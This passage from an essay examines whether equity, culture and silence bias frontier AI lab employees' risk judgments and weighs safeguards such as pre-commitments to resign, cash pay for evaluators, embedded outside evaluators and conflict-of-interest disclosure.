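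In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith accepts that people absorb the views of those around them, but he sees no strong reason to distrust in advance the conclusions he will reach at Anthropic. He has a point, because people absorb views at charities and universities too, and someone who decided beforehand to discount everything she came to believe at a lab could learn nothing from working there. Carlsmith was also better prepared than most recruits. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy working out and writing down his views on questions such as AI risk, and he often meets people in the field who wish they had time to do the same.

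Still, if Zarkesh is right, Carlsmith can predict the direction of the error, even if not its size. An Anthropic employee should expect to become too generous to Anthropic and too hard on OpenAI. That is a reason to require stronger evidence for conclusions that favor Anthropic or fault OpenAI, but not to reject them.

### Bad conduct without bent beliefs

Many of the harshest criticisms of the labs concern what the companies do, and would hold even if every employee saw the risks clearly. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence in such dangerous circumstances has a duty to do everything possible to change them. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares thinks Amodei came closest to answering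 when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares is accusing Amodei of evading the question, and a person who does that may still know the answer.

Critics who advise engineers never to work at a frontier lab tend to make both kinds of charge. They say that institutional pressure distorts what employees think. They also say that most safety work at the labs helps or excuses the training of ever more capable models, which could be true even if the safety researchers' beliefs were not distorted.

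Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether an employee's judgment is bent or the employee is just not saying what they think. In October 2026 a draft federal AI bill by Anthropic leaked, and Anthony Cimino, the head of the company's federal affairs team, defended it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wrote that Cimino did not understand, "or at least does not acknowledge", its central problem. If Cimino didn't understand, his judgment may be bent, though he may also just disagree with Mowshowitz. If he understood but would not say so, he was doing what companies pay people in his role to do.

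A company can also act irresponsibly even if its staff are responsible. An evaluator may describe a danger accurately and her manager may pass the report on, but the company may release the model anyway because nobody has the job of asking whether it should be in the race. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) argues similarly that many individuals at Anthropic wholeheartedly pursue the good, but that an organisation of thousands can coordinate only around something very simple, here the idea that they are the good guys. He thinks the organisation ends up gaining power by whatever means let its members keep seeing themselves that way. He doesn't accuse them of pretending, and says they have made serious sacrifices to live up to the image. His essay is openly speculative, and he imagines some of the history in it, including the company's founding.

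Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, including its decision to drop its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of these matters better, but said they were far outweighed by the safety decisions that had cost it money. He pointed out that the company had supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, filtered its models heavily for biological dangers, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

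These decisions are good evidence against the idea that people at Anthropic talk themselves into whatever is most profitable. They are weaker evidence against Zarkesh's view that the company will give up money for safety but resist giving up its position at the frontier. Amodei's own defence relies on that position. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry, and says it is hugely more effective if the company is at the frontier. But some of Anthropic's recent decisions put its position at risk. Zarkesh himself credits it with delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

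### Frightened employees

Some employees who have stayed at Anthropic are openly alarmed about AI, which would be surprising if company culture made people complacent. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave up his equity there, two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his warning while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct that people at Anthropic really believe AI could kill everyone. He also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems.

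Marks also said that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, that counts against the idea that pay and colleagues steadily calm people down, because senior staff have usually had the most of both. But this is only his impression, and senior staff differ in other ways. They see more of the evidence, and many at Anthropic joined early because they were already worried.

Amodei's own estimates suggest the same thing. In a 2022 internal memo, which the Post found in court records, he put the chance that AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30%. The 25% he has since given publicly, for things going "really, really badly", is in the middle of that range, even though his shares are now worth about $20 billion. The wording differs, and he had already founded Anthropic when he wrote the memo, so it can't show what he would think if he had never started the company.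 But it is a rare case of a private estimate made years before a public one, and his fortune doesn't seem to have lowered his estimate.

By late November, the alarm had spread well beyond a few named individuals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark unless he was referring to senior researchers, or only to Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even when doing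 so was costly.

Mills's sources are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Her report and the public statements still make it very hard to believe that lab employees in general have lost their fear of AI. Silence about that fear is a better explanation for some of the calm that outsiders see. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but he hears them express fear in private.

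Employees can fear AI and still be biased about their own lab. According to Marks, AI developers keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Zarkesh came to distrust the second reason, which an employee can hold while putting the chance of extinction above 10%. Coxon used the same reason to explain why people at Anthropic keep racing. At OpenAI, where he had worked before, he thought the problem was that many people had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. If he is right, surveying employees only about how dangerous AI is could detect the problem at OpenAI but would miss the one at Anthropic.

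A better survey would ask employees of every frontier lab to estimate, for each lab including their own, the chance of a catastrophe if that lab were the first to build superhuman AI. If each lab's staff ranked their own lab as the safest, at most one group could be right. Anthropic's staff might be that group, but the other groups' answers would show how easily people come to believe that their own employer is the safest.

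## Which safeguards could protect a judgment, and how well would they work?

A survey showing that lab employees favour their own company would not help an evaluator who has to judge a new model next week. She can take some precautions herself, while others need her employer's agreement or hand part of the judgment to outsiders. Some address the money at stake, some the influence of colleagues and mission, and some the silence of people who already see the danger. No published study compares lab employees who had one of these safeguards with employees who did not, so the evidence in the last column is mostly indirect.

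| Safeguard | Money | Culture | Silence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing one's views before joining | No | Makes a change visible | Partly | No |
| Agreeing on freedom to write | No | No | Yes | No |
| Keeping friends outside the company | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Living well below one's salary | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Deciding in advance when to leave | Yes | Yes | No | No |
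| Cash pay for risk evaluators | Mostly | No | Partly | Not at a lab |
| Shares that pay out only if AI goes well | Partly | No | No | No |
| Binding pledges to donate | Partly | No | No | One person's account |
| Asking candidates about money | Partly | Could make it worse | No | No |
| Evaluators from outside | Yes, if the lab doesn't pay them | Partly | Partly | First results in late 2026 |
| Disclosing the conflict of interest | No | No | No | Yes, with mixed results |

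### What an employee can do alone

Carlsmith had published his main views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic. When he announced the move, he repeated that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Outsiders therefore have an early record of his views, which they lack in Zarkesh's case. If Carlsmith's estimate falls, they can ask him which evidence changed it, although some of that evidence may be confidential.

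He also settled in advance what he could say. Anthropic must approve public writing about his work there, but he can write freely about other topics, including AI, if he makes clear he speaks only for himself. He recognised that informal pressure, confidential information and a busy job could still keep him quiet, and said he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, to limit his new colleagues' influence on him. Zarkesh likewise urges his former colleagues to meet people at other labs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, by Koehler and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2024), warns employees against talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success. It suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group. Outside contacts should help most if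 they disagree with the company, and an Anthropic employee whose outside friends all used to work there won't hear many new objections.

As a last, financial precaution, Carlsmith wanted to be comfortable both with leaving and with a fall in the value of his equity, or of AI shares in general, some of which he already owned. A commenter on Elmore's *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a post urging lab employees to quit, suggested living well below a lab salary and saving most of the rest. An employee who does this can afford to resign, but she may still want the money she would lose. For example, she might live on $100,000 a year and have $16 million in unvested stock.

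People may also not know how much the money attracts them. One applicant for a safety job at a frontier lab promised several people close to him that he would donate any pay above what he could earn elsewhere. He thought the promise was only a precaution, but he almost immediately became much less interested in the job. Until then he hadn't noticed that the money attracted him. This is one person's account of his own feelings, but other applicants could easily repeat the experiment.

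### Deciding in advance when to leave

The same commenter proposed that employees publicly set "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", at which they would leave. These are pre-commitments, decisions recorded in advance about what to do if a stated event occurs. A usable one might look like this invented example, written in March 2027:

- *Event.* Before 1 March 2028, my company releases a model without a safeguard that its published safety policy requires for that model.
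- *Review dates.* 1 September 2027 and 1 March 2028, even if nothing seems wrong.
- *Judge.* A university researcher who owns no AI shares and has never worked at a lab. She decides from public documents whether the event has occurred. I may send her one page of argument.
- *Action.* If she says it has, I resign within 30 days, whatever stock I lose.
- *Changes.* I may change these terms only on a review date, with her written consent, and never while she is considering a case.

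A vaguer version would be "I will leave if my company stops taking safety seriously." Suppose the company then releases a model without a required safeguard. The employee might reason that a company that didn't care would never have admitted the lapse and promised a fix, as hers did. The following year it says nothing about a similar lapse, but a rival has behaved worse, so her company still looks serious by industry standards. She can go on like this for years without feeling that she has broken her promise. She could make the same arguments under the detailed version, but she would have to persuade someone who hasn't spent those years among her colleagues.

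Even a well-written pre-commitment covers only the events its author foresaw. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking for himself in an interview, said he couldn't name a test result at which he would stop developing AI. If an AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, he thought the decision would depend largely on what a pause could achieve, since governments and other companies might act in response or might laugh and carry on.

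That is a good reason not to make every event a red line. An event that is hard to interpret could instead require the employee to explain in writing to the outside judge why she is staying. A harder problem is that the judge can't see confidential evidence, so the pre-commitment may fail in the cases that only insiders know about.

The rule about changes also matters, because a commitment is weak if whoever made it can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Even Anthropic's public commitments to slow down or stop did not last.

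### Changing how the company pays and hires

Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash to address the conflict of interest he described. A commenter objected that replacing a thousand employees' equity would cost a large lab about $600 million a year. But few of those employees evaluate risk, and at the same rate, replacing the equity of fifty evaluators would cost about $30 million a year. Equity is worth far more at Anthropic now, but a listed company can sell the shares it would have given its evaluators and pay them with the proceeds.

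Recruitment is a more serious problem. An evaluator who accepts a fixed sum gains nothing if the share price later rises, and at Anthropic such a rise could have made her rich. Carlsmith worried that if safety staff were paid much less than their colleagues, strong researchers who care about both safety and money would choose other work. A lab could offer more cash to compensate, but it would have to guess how much the shares will gain.

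Another commenter argued that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else, because their colleagues would then see them as part of the team and be more likely to respect a costly warning. Scholl replied that a company should respond to a risk estimate according to rules set beforehand, however loyal the evaluator seems. The commenter agreed but doubted that the labs work that way, and still favoured paying evaluators in cash.

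Cash pay would also do little to reduce the conflict of interest for founders, who have the most influence and already own their shares. To remove that conflict, they would have to sell their shares or give them away.

A third commenter suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. If the shares pay out only when the holder's own company succeeds, she still has a reason to want it ahead of its competitors, but if any company's success counts, she could urge her employer to stop without hurting her chance of a payout. Either way, someone would have to decide when AI had gone well enough, and holders would want that person to be easy to satisfy.

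Binding pledges to donate shares reduce what an employee personally stands to lose, but they can increase how much she wants the price to rise. According to the Anthropic employee who pledged half of their equity, the company gives three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. For later employees, it gives one dollar for every dollar, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee pledges shares worth $1 million and the company matches them in shares, so that charities can expect $4 million. If the price falls by 20%, the charities lose $800,000, whereas she would have lost $200,000 by keeping her shares. If she cares about those charities as much as about her own money, the pledge has made her conflict of interest worse. Selling the shares as soon as she can and donating the cash would solve this.

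She could also refuse the equity, but then the charities would get nothing. Carlsmith guessed that many people who share his charitable aims should be glad that some Anthropic staff accepted their equity, depending on how much those staff eventually give and to whom. He may be right, but the donations don't make the employee's judgment more reliable.

Anthropic has also tried to address the influence of money when hiring, by asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Fore quotes a candidate who answered, "I was honest and said no, I would not be happy", so the question could count against people for being candid. Some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews, and a coach can easily supply a more acceptable answer. Even a sincere answer only describes how someone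 feels before she has the shares. If the question works, it will select people who believe strongly in the mission, and they may be the most reluctant to conclude that Anthropic should stop.

### Bringing in outside evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Six METR employees work at Anthropic with equipment it supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto their reports.

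METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, and they conducted about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

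METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was more hesitant in the unpublished version it showed METR, putting the most likely figure just below two and calling a higher one plausible, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

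This suggests that outside evaluators can help make employees' private doubts public. People at Anthropic had already written down their doubts, so nobody needed to correct their beliefs. The public learned of those doubts because METR could read the private report and describe it. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's review, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore had to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

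On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are better than those in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish an evaluation of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the new terms for Apollo, which has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

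However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These limits could prevent false rumours, but they would also make it hard to report that researchers are privately more frightened than their company admits.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Several safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

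Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has more to gain from the industry's growth than METR does. Mowshowitz says that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

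METR is in a better position financially but not socially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. He also argues that METR has too few people for the task and that Anthropic can end its access at any time, whereas a bank cannot shut out a government supervisor. If social surroundings bend judgment more than equity does, placing evaluators inside the company for months could make the problem worse. Rotating the evaluators, or choosing some from outside the Bay Area, might help.

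### Disclosing the conflict of interest

An employee can disclose her shares at no cost, but this may not help the people she advises. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Guessers saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Before guessing, they received a suggestion from an adviser who had been able to study the jar closely. In one group, the advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more if it was high, and the researchers told the guessers this in only one of them.

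| How advisers earned more | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led the advisers to raise their suggestions by $4. The guessers became more suspicious, but they subtracted only about $2.70 more from the suggestions, so their guesses ended up higher. Cain and colleagues argue that advisers exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so once they had given a warning, and because they expected the guessers to discount their advice.

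Later experiments have had mixed results on whether disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which it worked often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Lab employees with biased beliefs are not lying, so they have no reason to exaggerate more after disclosing their shares. But their sincerity makes it harder for listeners to discount what they say.

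The 80,000 Hours article on working at a lab recommends an essay by Karnofsky on how AI companies can reduce risks. A footnote discloses that he co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader who finds the footnote knows that Karnofsky has a conflict of interest, but not how much it has affected his advice.
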